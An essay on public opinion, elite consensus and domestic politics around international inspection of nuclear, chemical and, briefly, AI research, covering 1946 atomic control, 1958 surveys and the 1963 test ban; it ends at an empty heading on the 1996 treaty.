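# Public Support and Elite Consensus for International Inspection of Dangerous Research

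## What inspection requires and who must agree to it

In an international inspection, outsiders examine a country's laboratories, factories, military bases or computing sites to check whether its government is keeping a promise about a dangerous technology. Two standing bodies carry out most inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical stocks and plants. No comparable body exists for biological research or advanced artificial intelligence, though such bodies have been proposed for both.

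Americans have mostly told pollsters that they favour international inspection, including, in 2004, inspection of biological research laboratories. Yet agreements that provide for inspection are rare, and several have failed in the US Senate or collapsed after a change of government. A common explanation is that polarised politics prevents such agreements. Judging that explanation requires knowing what inspectors ask of the country they visit and who in that country can refuse.

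### What inspectors do

Inspection starts with a declaration, in which a state lists the sites and materials that the agreement covers. Inspectors then make routine visits to compare the list with what they find. The American Chemical Society describes routine chemical inspections as cooperative events. By June 2014 the OPCW had made more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries, and had visited about 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites its members had declared.

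Routine visits will not find a site that a state left off its list, so the chemical weapons treaty also provides for challenge inspections at short notice. Any member that suspects another can request one at any facility on the other's territory, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. No member did so in the treaty's first quarter-century. The IAEA has a milder tool called complementary access, which usually requires at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already working. Such powers may have an effect even if they are rarely used. In *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, Shearer (1984), a US Air Force colonel, argued that the opportunity to inspect matters more than the visits themselves, because any leak or small mistake could then lead to an inspection.

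Nuclear inspectors count and weigh items, measure their radiation, and take small samples for analysis in the IAEA's laboratories. Seals and cameras monitor the items between visits, which gives the agency what it calls "continuity of knowledge".

Somebody still has to decide what all this data means. Shearer calls collecting and evaluating the data "monitoring" and uses "verification" for the whole process, including the political judgement of whether a state has broken its word. The American standard at the time was "adequate" verification, which meant the ability to detect cheating on a militarily significant scale early enough to respond. What counts as adequate depends on how far one trusts the other side and how much it could gain by cheating, so two senators with the same briefing can disagree in good faith, though they can also do so in bad faith.

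### Why research is harder to inspect than a stockpile

The easiest things to control are large, slow to build and good for only one purpose. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, since a shipyard could hardly hide a hull that took years to finish. They failed to limit air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft for this reason.

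Research is harder to inspect than battleships or aircraft factories were. Most of it is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment and skills serve peaceful and harmful ends, and it is small in scale. Shearer noted that biological and chemical weapons need no large, obvious plant and that the work resembles ordinary commercial research, which makes satellites nearly useless. Inspectors therefore have to go indoors and examine freezers and notebooks as well as buildings. Much of what they see there will be outside their remit, such as an unpatented process or the layout of a defence laboratory. Computing sites pose a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that physical inspection may be much harder at AI data centres on military installations, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting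 trade secrets by showing inspectors only randomly chosen chips or racks.

### Reciprocity

A state that wants to send inspectors abroad must normally admit them at home, and much of the domestic opposition begins with this requirement. During the Cold War, a US senator suggested that Americans probably did not want communists running around their defence plants. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not much like Soviet colonels walking through its secret design shop. The exchange appears in *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

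Shearer expected trouble from American companies with proprietary information to protect, and from anyone who cared about sovereignty or personal rights. The U.S. Code's current rules for chemical inspections support that expectation. If consent to a challenge inspection in the United States is withheld, the government must get a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause.

Other countries have had their own reasons to keep inspectors out. In the early 1930s, British ministers feared that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning military stocks so low that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that concealed weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he slept. Iraq obstructed those searches even after it had suspended the programmes.

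Coe and Vaynman, who tell both stories, model the problem as a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge -k + \delta\lambda(W - V)$

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Arming costs $k$ and succeeds in any one period with probability $\lambda$. Success is worth $W$, the state's prospects in a conflict once newly armed, compared with $V$, what it gets if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is what the state risks by cheating, which is the surplus $S$ from the deal multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because the rival detects a failed attempt (probability $\tau$). The factor $\delta$ discounts the future.

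Inspectors raise $\tau$, which makes honesty the better choice. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war, and a rival that has learned enough may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, no level of access will make an agreement work.

If that is the full explanation, polarisation is mostly a symptom. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics is difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The chemical treaty is an awkward case for them, because the institutions that held the secrets thought the risk tolerable. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's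 inspection rules, but some members of Congress still objected that inspectors would expose military and business secrets. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role, arguing in a 2026 book that the uncertainty after a change of leader or a bout of unrest can make an agreement possible.

### Four places where an agreement can stop

Domestic opponents can stop an agreement during negotiation, at ratification, when the legislature writes the implementing law, or years later, when a government decides whether to stay in.

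Governments negotiate internally before they negotiate with each other. In Washington, the State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons laboratories have all shaped what American negotiators could offer. SIPRI found that officials who disliked an agreement often attacked its verifiability instead of its purpose. Demanding inspection can also be a way to block an agreement. Gerard Smith, who led the American team in the first strategic arms talks, recalled that President Nixon told it to call for on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. In one compilation of proposals from the period, 20 of 22 American proposals included intrusive monitoring, compared with six of nine Soviet ones, and SIPRI could not tell how many of them either side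 had meant seriously. This also complicates the polls, because a voter who wants inspection and a politician who insists on it to wreck the talks would give a pollster the same answer.

The American system is most unusual in how it ratifies treaties. The Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". According to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, the Continental Congress had a similar rule, under which nine of the thirteen states had to approve a treaty. If all 100 senators vote, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. Because the fraction applies only to senators present and voting, absences change these numbers slightly. With 94 voting, 63 can approve and 32 can block. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, and a president whose party has 53 must find 14 votes on the other side.

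Outright rejection, as with the nuclear test ban in 1999, is only the most visible way to lose. The Foreign Relations Committee can simply decline to act, and the treaty then sits there from one Congress to the next. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) also points out that reservations need only a simple majority, so 51 senators can attach terms that the other country may not accept. Rynearson, a long-serving Senate lawyer, derived this power from the Senate's freedom to refuse altogether: a body that may withhold its consent for any reason may also set conditions on it. (The Senate itself does not ratify. It consents, and the president then ratifies.)

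Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote with an executive agreement. The 1972 accords with the Soviet Union included both a treaty on missile defences, which the Senate approved by a two-thirds vote, and an executive agreement setting interim limits on missiles, which both houses approved by simple majority. President Carter kept the easier option of an executive agreement for the next accord until late in the talks, then gave it up because he feared he would seem to be dodging the Senate.

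A ratified treaty can still stall if a country lacks a domestic law to carry it out. Inspectors need a legal right to enter private factories, and the factories need a legal duty to report what they make. Britain passed the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 to put the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law, as guidance from DESNZ (2016), its energy department, explains. The United States joined in April 1997 with no such law. Inspectors could visit its military stocks but not its chemical industry, the largest in the world, because the government had no power to declare private plants, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Even in US, Treaty to Halt Chemical Arms Is Unfulfilled*. In May 1998 the Senate passed the needed legislation as part of a bill on Iranian missiles that President Clinton had vowed to veto. The country had by then been in "technical non-compliance" for over a year,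 according to *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate; Future Uncertain* (Leklem, 1998).

The law passed that October as part of a large spending bill, and it restricted some of what the treaty had granted. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. Plants need not declare mixtures containing less than 80 per cent of certain listed chemicals, although American officials and industry had informally agreed on 30 per cent with other governments. The Congressional Research Service (2002) says the first two provisions were meant to protect national security and commercial secrets. But industry had not asked Congress for any of the exemptions, according to *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 essay by Smithson, a strong supporter of the treaty. Smithson also reported that two other countries had already told the head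 of the OPCW that they would copy the ban on exporting samples.

To last, an agreement has to survive every change of government on both sides. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned East-West accords, covering intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. In 2023 Russia also suspended its participation in the transparency arrangements of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

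### Support, salience, consensus and polarisation

Public support is the share of people who say they favour something, while salience is how much it matters to them when they judge politicians. A senator can safely vote against a popular treaty that few voters will remember. In September 1996, as a vote on the chemical weapons treaty approached, Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, warned senators in a letter about "illusory" arms deals. Clinton was well ahead and foreign policy hardly figured in the race, so the White House withdrew the treaty and did not make it an election issue. Shearer, however, thought popular enthusiasm for arms control did increase the pressure for agreements, especially before elections, even as support within the government rose and fell.

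Elite consensus means agreement among those who can approve or stop an accord: party leaders, legislators, the military, officials, experts and the affected industry. Bipartisanship is narrower and requires only that some members of both parties take the same side. The exemptions in the chemical law passed despite bipartisan objections, including from the Republican Pete Domenici and the Democrat Joseph Biden. The agreement among the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the manufacturers was not enough to win Congress's support.

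Polarisation can mean that the parties are far apart on policy or that they dislike each other. In the first case, one party may want strict inspection while the other wants no foreigners in American plants. In the second, a senator may refuse an acceptable treaty because a president from the other party signed it. A better text can narrow a policy gap, but hostility should make votes depend on who proposes the text. The two are seldom easy to separate in real cases. Dole came out for the chemical treaty in April 1997, after the election. The timing suggests that party politics had come to matter less, but the Senate was also about to attach conditions to its consent, so what he endorsed was not quite what he had warned against.

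Most of the evidence is American, partly because the United States keeps so much of the public record: senators vote by name, committees publish their hearings, and pollsters have asked about inspection for decades. The other reason is political. According to SIPRI, arms control experts at the time commonly said that verification was "strictly an American concern". Soviet leaders distrusted Washington at least as much as Washington distrusted them, but only a few people at the top needed reassurance, and they could learn a great deal from American newspapers and budget documents. An American president had to convince a divided Senate while rival agencies and the press watched. West Europeans tended to see the preoccupation with verification as a product of American political culture. Findings about the Senate's two-thirds vote therefore apply poorly to a parliamentary system in which the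 government commands a majority, and findings about public opinion apply even less well to a state where a handful of people decide.

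## Atomic energy control in 1946 and the first polls on inspection

The most detailed early American plan for controlling atomic energy began with an argument against relying on inspectors. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare a position for the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson's committee passed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, who chaired the group; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; and executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. The plan appeared in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

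Until then officials had thought mainly of inspection. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime research, had proposed a UN inspection system under which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses at the end of the process, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The consultants also started with inspection but gave it up.

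Their reason was partly that making atomic energy for industry and making it for bombs are, for most of the way, the same process. If every country ran its own mines and plants and promised only to stop short of making weapons, inspectors would have to watch every stage from ore to weapon, and no single check would be reliable enough on its own. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were watching, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of, and an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science.

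The consultants thought the human difficulties were worse. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would question staff of every rank and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. The inspectors would also have partial access to industrial secrets, which Americans would resent as much as anyone. Few first-rate scientists would want the job. Because each country would fear that its rivals were cheating, each would have a strong reason to cheat first.

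The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments altogether. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a UN Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and it would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material for bombs. Countries could keep power stations and most research. The scheme depended on the fact that no chain reaction is possible without uranium. It also made the inspectors' job much easier, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that none would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. It was also to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not technically possible.

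The plan would not have required the United States to disarm at the start. Acheson's committee stressed that it left open when the country would stop making bombs. The committee also estimated that the information Washington would have to disclose just to hold the talks might save as much as a year for a well-equipped country that otherwise needed five years to build a bomb.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

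President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch rewrote parts of it. He delivered his version on 14 June 1946. It promised violators swift and certain punishment and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so Moscow could not use it to protect itself or an ally. It left mining and refining to private industry under licence or inspection. It also called for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the United States had given up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned a good deal in the early stages and then walked away having given up little. They suggest several motives, including a wish to protect private business and Baruch's reluctance to simply deliver somebody else's plan.

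Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, though it was probably of little practical value to either side. If a great power had been caught building bombs, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, whatever the voting rules were.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing Baruch's order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and methods for ensuring compliance would follow. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. According to *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time in Papers Past, Gromyko told a private meeting at the end of July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that cooperation among nations was the only guarantee.

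The proposal can easily be read as a plan to disarm the Americans and then argue about the rest. The US ambassador in Moscow read it that way. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) called it "thoroughly disingenuous" and said that it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

But the Soviets had reason to object. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and a survey of Soviet uranium and industry would have shown the Americans where both were located. A country that may have to survive an atomic attack has good reason to keep those locations secret. SIPRI summarises the Soviet view as holding that verification without disarmament was tantamount to espionage, and accepts that the fear was partly justified, because the methods that reveal cheating also reveal targets. Its best example comes from 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed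 that American and Soviet aircraft should photograph each other's territory. The flights might have eased American leaders' fear of a surprise attack, but they could also have given the US Strategic Air Command accurate locations for Soviet nuclear forces, which were the main thing it lacked to destroy them.

A Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, later compared the American approach to quarrelling over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. SIPRI replied on the Americans' behalf that there is little sense in shooting the bear before finding out whether the skin will keep. Both positions were reasonable for the country that held them, but each would have left the other side exposed during the transition. The original Acheson-Lilienthal plan did not solve that problem either, since it also let the United States keep its bombs while the Authority was being set up.

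The Soviet position changed over time. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files that show Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist in the Soviet delegation, complaining in October 1946 that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies to the Soviet position, and Stalin agreed. In 1947 the Soviet Union described an inspection commission with extensive powers, but SIPRI reads the offer as keeping the old condition that states must destroy their weapons first. By then the UN commission had endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made that majority useless. The talks continued until November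 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### What Americans made of it

While the diplomats argued, social scientists studied how much of this had reached the public. The Social Science Research Council, an American academic body, planned a nationwide survey with money from the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation. The survey ran in two rounds, in June and August 1946, before and after the navy's atomic tests at Bikini. One team ran a conventional poll, and another held intensive interviews in which people explained their answers. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) gives the full results. Eberhart (1947), who worked on the interviews, summarised them for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

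Ninety-eight per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb, but a third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as loose as "to work for peace". Among those who said they had voted in 1944, a fifth could not say.

The interviewers asked people who did know of the UN whether it should control the bomb, and the overwhelming majority said no. Most thought the proposal meant handing the secret to foreign countries, so their answers should not be counted as opposition to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, still less to inspection. Isolationism does not explain the result either, because large majorities rejected the idea that the country should keep to itself, and those familiar with the UN agreed that it should be able to settle disputes between the United States and other countries. Respondents became protective when the question was about something specific, such as the bomb or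 a loan to Britain.

Many of the opinions were inconsistent. Most of those who wanted to keep the bomb from the UN had said moments earlier that other countries would soon build their own. Only two in a hundred thought that others never could. Yet many reasoned as if the monopoly would last, and some argued that it made peace easier to keep. Well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before anyone else had the bomb, while a quarter agreed with the experts that there was no defence. Eberhart attributed the optimism to great faith in American science.

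People were not very worried about the bomb either. Half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. The unworried were busy, saw no use in worrying about what they could not change, or left the matter to those in charge. Hardly any of them thought the bomb harmless. One accepted that it could destroy whole cities but added, "I let the government worry about it."

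The public had firmer views on Russia. Most people doubted that it could be relied on to be friendly, and almost nobody was consistently favourable to it. In March, *Public Favors Firm Tone With Russia, No Appeasement, National Poll Finds* (Gallup, 1946) had already reported overwhelming disapproval of Soviet conduct after Moscow kept troops in Iran past the agreed date. An American negotiator therefore had a public that knew and cared little about the plan, but would probably have recognised and disliked a concession to Stalin.

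### Why there was no agreement in 1946

Superpower conflict stopped the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and nothing in the Soviet documents suggests that he would have traded it for a place in an international authority. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko was recalling this long after the events, but his account fits what both governments did. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, also blames the turmoil of the period, including the division of Europe and the Berlin blockade. Much of that came after the vote of December 1946, so it better explains why nobody revived the plan than why it failed.

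American domestic politics made the offer worse. Baruch's deference to private industry and his insistence on punishment gave Moscow easy grounds for refusal. But it is much harder to argue that a better offer would have succeeded, because even the original plan would have put Soviet uranium under foreign control while the Americans still had bombs.

Polarisation explains very little about atomic energy control in 1946. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 American opinion surveys with government decisions on four arms control initiatives, beginning with atomic energy in 1945. Opinion on arms control split increasingly along party lines only after the Vietnam War, and Graham does not think the split caused the later failures. In 1946, Eberhart found something closer to a consensus against giving up the bomb.

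That consensus might still have mattered. Acheson's committee expected national legislatures to act on any UN plan, but the Senate never had to because Moscow had already refused. If Stalin had agreed, senators would have faced voters who thought international control meant giving away the secret. Some of that opposition rested on a misunderstanding, and a president might have talked people out of it. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude more generally that the public can push governments towards cooperation but is also poorly informed and open to manipulation.

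### Evan's poll and "inspection by the people"

Twelve years later, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs and were building long-range missiles, a group at Columbia University took up inspection again. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) argued that inspectors could make evasion extremely difficult, though never impossible. Some of the 1946 objections now looked weaker. Melman estimated that inspecting all six American plants producing bomb material would take between 300 and 2,400 inspectors, depending on how far one trusted instruments. To see whether good people would take the work, he polled Columbia's science, engineering and political science faculties. More than half replied, and 68 per cent of those said they would consider a two-year appointment, but only 16 per cent would have made it a career.

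Weapons hidden before the inspectors arrived were a harder problem. Two of Melman's colleagues tried to estimate how much an American factory had produced from records of what it had consumed, but the estimates were too inaccurate for checking a declared stockpile. However, making the weapons would take many workers, who would all have to keep the secret, and one defector could reveal it. Melman calculated that 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate a big country, would take between 40,000 and 80,000 man-years of labour.

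Melman called his solution "inspection by the people". The treaty would make it every citizen's duty to report violations. The international inspectorate would get broadcasting time and newspaper space to explain the agreement and describe possible signs of a secret arms project, such as suspicious accidents and parts made to unusual tolerances. Citizens would write to the inspectorate by ordinary post. To check that nobody was opening or stopping the letters, the inspectorate would regularly mail itself test letters from all over the country. It would also protect informants and, if necessary, help them move abroad.

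To find out whether people would cooperate, William Evan, a Columbia professor, arranged national surveys in six countries, mostly through Gallup's American institute and its affiliates. Interviewers first asked whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would "make sure, by regular inspection" that no nation, including Russia and the United States, made nuclear bombs or missiles. They then asked whether reporting secret attempts to make such weapons should be each person's duty, and finally whether respondents would themselves report "someone" in their country whom they knew to be secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

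| Country | Favour inspection (%) | Favour a duty to report (%) | Would report personally (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Great Britain | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Scientists and engineers, the people most likely to know of a secret weapons project, were more favourable than the general public. Melman thought that even if only half of those who said yes acted on their answer, they would be a formidable obstacle to cheating.

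These are large majorities, but the question was fairly easy to agree with. The phrase "make sure" implies that inspection would work, which experts disputed, and the wording doesn't mention foreigners inspecting factories in the respondent's own country. The American figures also don't show that opinion had reversed since 1946. Americans were asked then about giving the UN a weapon that only their country had, and in 1958 about an organisation that would check the Russians as well. The same person could sensibly have opposed the first and supported the second.

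Graham estimated that support of 70 to 79 per cent is enough to make the American political system act. The United States entered talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958, but no worldwide inspectorate followed. Graham's rule concerns decisions the United States could make alone, and an inspectorate also needed Soviet agreement. He also found that Americans were about twice as aware of nuclear weapons as of negotiations to control them. Even if a large majority supported an idea like Evan's, perhaps few of them would have noticed if nothing came of it.

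Portnoy (1971) pointed out a more basic flaw in the third question when he reassessed the scheme in *Arms Control Procedure*. The "someone" it asked about might be a criminal, a foreign agent or a private company. The most worrying violator of an arms treaty is the government, and Evan never asked people whether they would report their own. In the United States, more people said they would report to the new organisation than wanted it to exist, which makes more sense if many of them were imagining a spy. A Norwegian survey in 1964 also found overwhelming support for popular inspection, but Portnoy still thought willingness to report one's own government would be the hardest condition to meet.

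An informant would run a serious risk. Both superpowers had laws that severely punished disclosing security secrets, and repealing them would not stop an employer or a neighbour from taking revenge. Others had suggested rewards and asylum. The physicist Leo Szilard imagined offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and leave the country. Portnoy could not see how an international body would provide any of this if a hostile government objected. He thought a legal duty to report would not help much, because people who receive contradictory orders from their government usually do nothing. Melman had already conceded that the scheme could not be relied on in the Soviet Union, where citizens could not safely criticise the state, so it would have worked best in the countries the Americans were least worried about.

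False reports might also swamp the inspectorate, whether sent by mistaken citizens or deliberately by a cheating government. Portnoy looked for a model in the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and dismissed about 95 per cent without asking the accused government for comment. He suggested sending arms control reports to the rival power, which would compare them with its own intelligence before demanding an explanation or, as a last resort, a visit. But that would give one side's military secrets to the other, and Portnoy admitted that a rival might insist on a visit that the accused country regarded as spying, which would repeat the quarrel of 1946.

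Portnoy did not abandon the idea, but at first he wanted it only to supplement other methods, perhaps for a ban on missiles with several warheads, which satellites could not tell from missiles with one. In 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population report violations to an international agency, and Khrushchev replied that he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time". By 1971, Portnoy wrote, politicians and academics had almost completely ignored the idea for years.

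## Nuclear test bans: ratified in 1963, rejected in 1999

In 1960 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating in Geneva to ban nuclear tests. The two Western governments wanted teams of foreigners to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet diplomats resisted, although Khrushchev said that year that he would let the whole Soviet population report violations, which would have been a much greater intrusion. The talks produced a treaty that needed no inspectors, and the US Senate approved it in 1963 by 80 votes to 19. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty that provided for inspectors, although most Americans supported it.

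### How many inspections a year

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 fallout from a fifteen-megaton American explosion reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one man's death, and public alarm about radiation grew in many countries. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban.

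The scientists proposed a network of 170 control posts to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But small explosions and small earthquakes look much the same on a seismograph, so inspectors might have to visit the site. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or how the control organisation would decide whether an inspection was needed. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the resulting dispute through declassified American documents.

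In January 1959 President Eisenhower's science advisers announced new data from American underground tests. The data suggested that many more earthquakes would resemble explosions than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so a ban would need more inspections. The Soviet delegates called this a diversion and refused to discuss it. They also challenged the numbers, and they were right. The US Air Force office that analysed the data had substantially overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake.

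Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a cheat could muffle an underground explosion by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that this effect, called decoupling, was real, but that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents and supporters of a ban each chose the assumptions about how easy evasion would be that suited their position.

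The United States sharply reduced its demand for inspections over four years. In June 1959 officials discussed 100 a year, and John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that even 100 was enough. By the early 1960s the usual American figure was 20, about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. President Kennedy's officials then treated eight to ten as sufficient to deter cheating, and Kennedy himself was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet figure was usually three. The Soviet Union withdrew it in late 1961, but about a year later Khrushchev suggested that he might accept two or three. By early 1963 the Soviet figure was three and the American figure was seven.

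Daley says that neither number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. This is slightly too strong, because the figure of 20 depended on an estimate of how many tremors there would be, which is a question for seismologists. But seismologists could not say why a fifth of those tremors was the right share to visit.

Khrushchev had his own reasons for keeping the number of inspections low. He told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection were working for governments that wanted to send spies into the Soviet Union. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev also wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". US Secretary of State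 Christian Herter would have accepted an imperfect system that made cheating risky, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one.

The two sides came closest in the spring of 1960. They had agreed in outline to ban everything except small underground tests and left the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris. Then on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, ending the prospect of an agreement at the summit.

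### Leaving underground tests out

In the summer of 1961, American negotiators offered to let Soviet or neutral experts examine US test sites if the Soviet Union would open its own in return. The visits were meant to prove that the United States was not preparing to test again. The Soviet government called the idea impractical, and on 1 September it began its largest series of tests up to then.

Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere, with no international control. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based partly on interviews with participants, call the offer almost revolutionary. Until then Western governments had always said that even a partial ban would need some international machinery. The officials who drafted the offer mainly wanted to embarrass the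 Soviet Union and did not expect it to accept. Khrushchev refused. But in November his government proposed a ban that each country would monitor for itself, along with a moratorium on underground tests, and cited the Western offer as evidence that national monitoring was good enough.

By 1963 the governments clearly could not agree on how inspections would work, so they settled on a partial ban. After a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June, Khrushchev dropped his objection to a treaty that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in late July. The treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. It required no inspections and set no limit on the number of underground tests.

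### Winning the Senate in 1963

Opinion on testing had swung widely. In polls collected by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a campaign group, 64 per cent of Americans in April 1957 were willing to stop testing if every other country, including Russia, did the same. A year later, after the launch of Sputnik, 60 per cent opposed stopping, but that question didn't mention what other countries would do. In July 1961, while both superpowers were still observing a voluntary halt, Americans favoured resuming tests unilaterally by more than two to one, according to Jacobson and Stein.

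Public opinion had changed by July 1963, when the pollster Louis Harris found that 73 per cent of Americans gave a test ban cautious support. The Democratic National Committee reprinted his column, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963). In August, after the signing, Gallup asked whether the Senate should approve the treaty, and 61 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said no and 21 per cent had no opinion. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the lower figure does not mean that support fell, and neither poll shows how many people the White House's campaign won over. Committed opposition seems to have been small. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites a survey that put it at about 13 per cent, but 21.5 per cent of men and 47.3 per cent of women either had no opinion or had not heard of the treaty.

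Kennedy was more worried about the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its lead only by testing energetically "in all environments", which the treaty would forbid. If they had said so at the Senate hearings, the treaty would probably have failed. They endorsed it on conditions, which Burr and Montford describe as commitments on nuclear testing and on improving the country's own means of detecting foreign tests. The administration promised a vigorous underground testing programme, strong weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric tests if Moscow broke the treaty.

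Some senators wanted the same promises from the president in writing. Press' *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), a newspaper report of 12 September, quotes Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, as saying that a letter from Kennedy would be "extremely helpful" in calming fears that the ban favoured Russia. It also names two leading opponents, Richard Russell and John Stennis, both Democrats with powerful positions on the Armed Services Committee. Kennedy's party had about two-thirds of the Senate, but with Democrats like these against him he needed Republican votes, and he treated the treaty as bipartisan from the start. The Senate approved it on 24 September, seven weeks after the signing.

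The elite therefore did agree on the treaty, but one condition of their agreement was more nuclear testing. Burr and Montford argue that by making underground tests routine, the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons. It did end their atmospheric tests, which had frightened the public. Because the treaty did not provide for inspections, the vote does not show whether 67 senators in 1963 would have accepted Soviet inspectors in Nevada.

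### What the 1996 treaty offered

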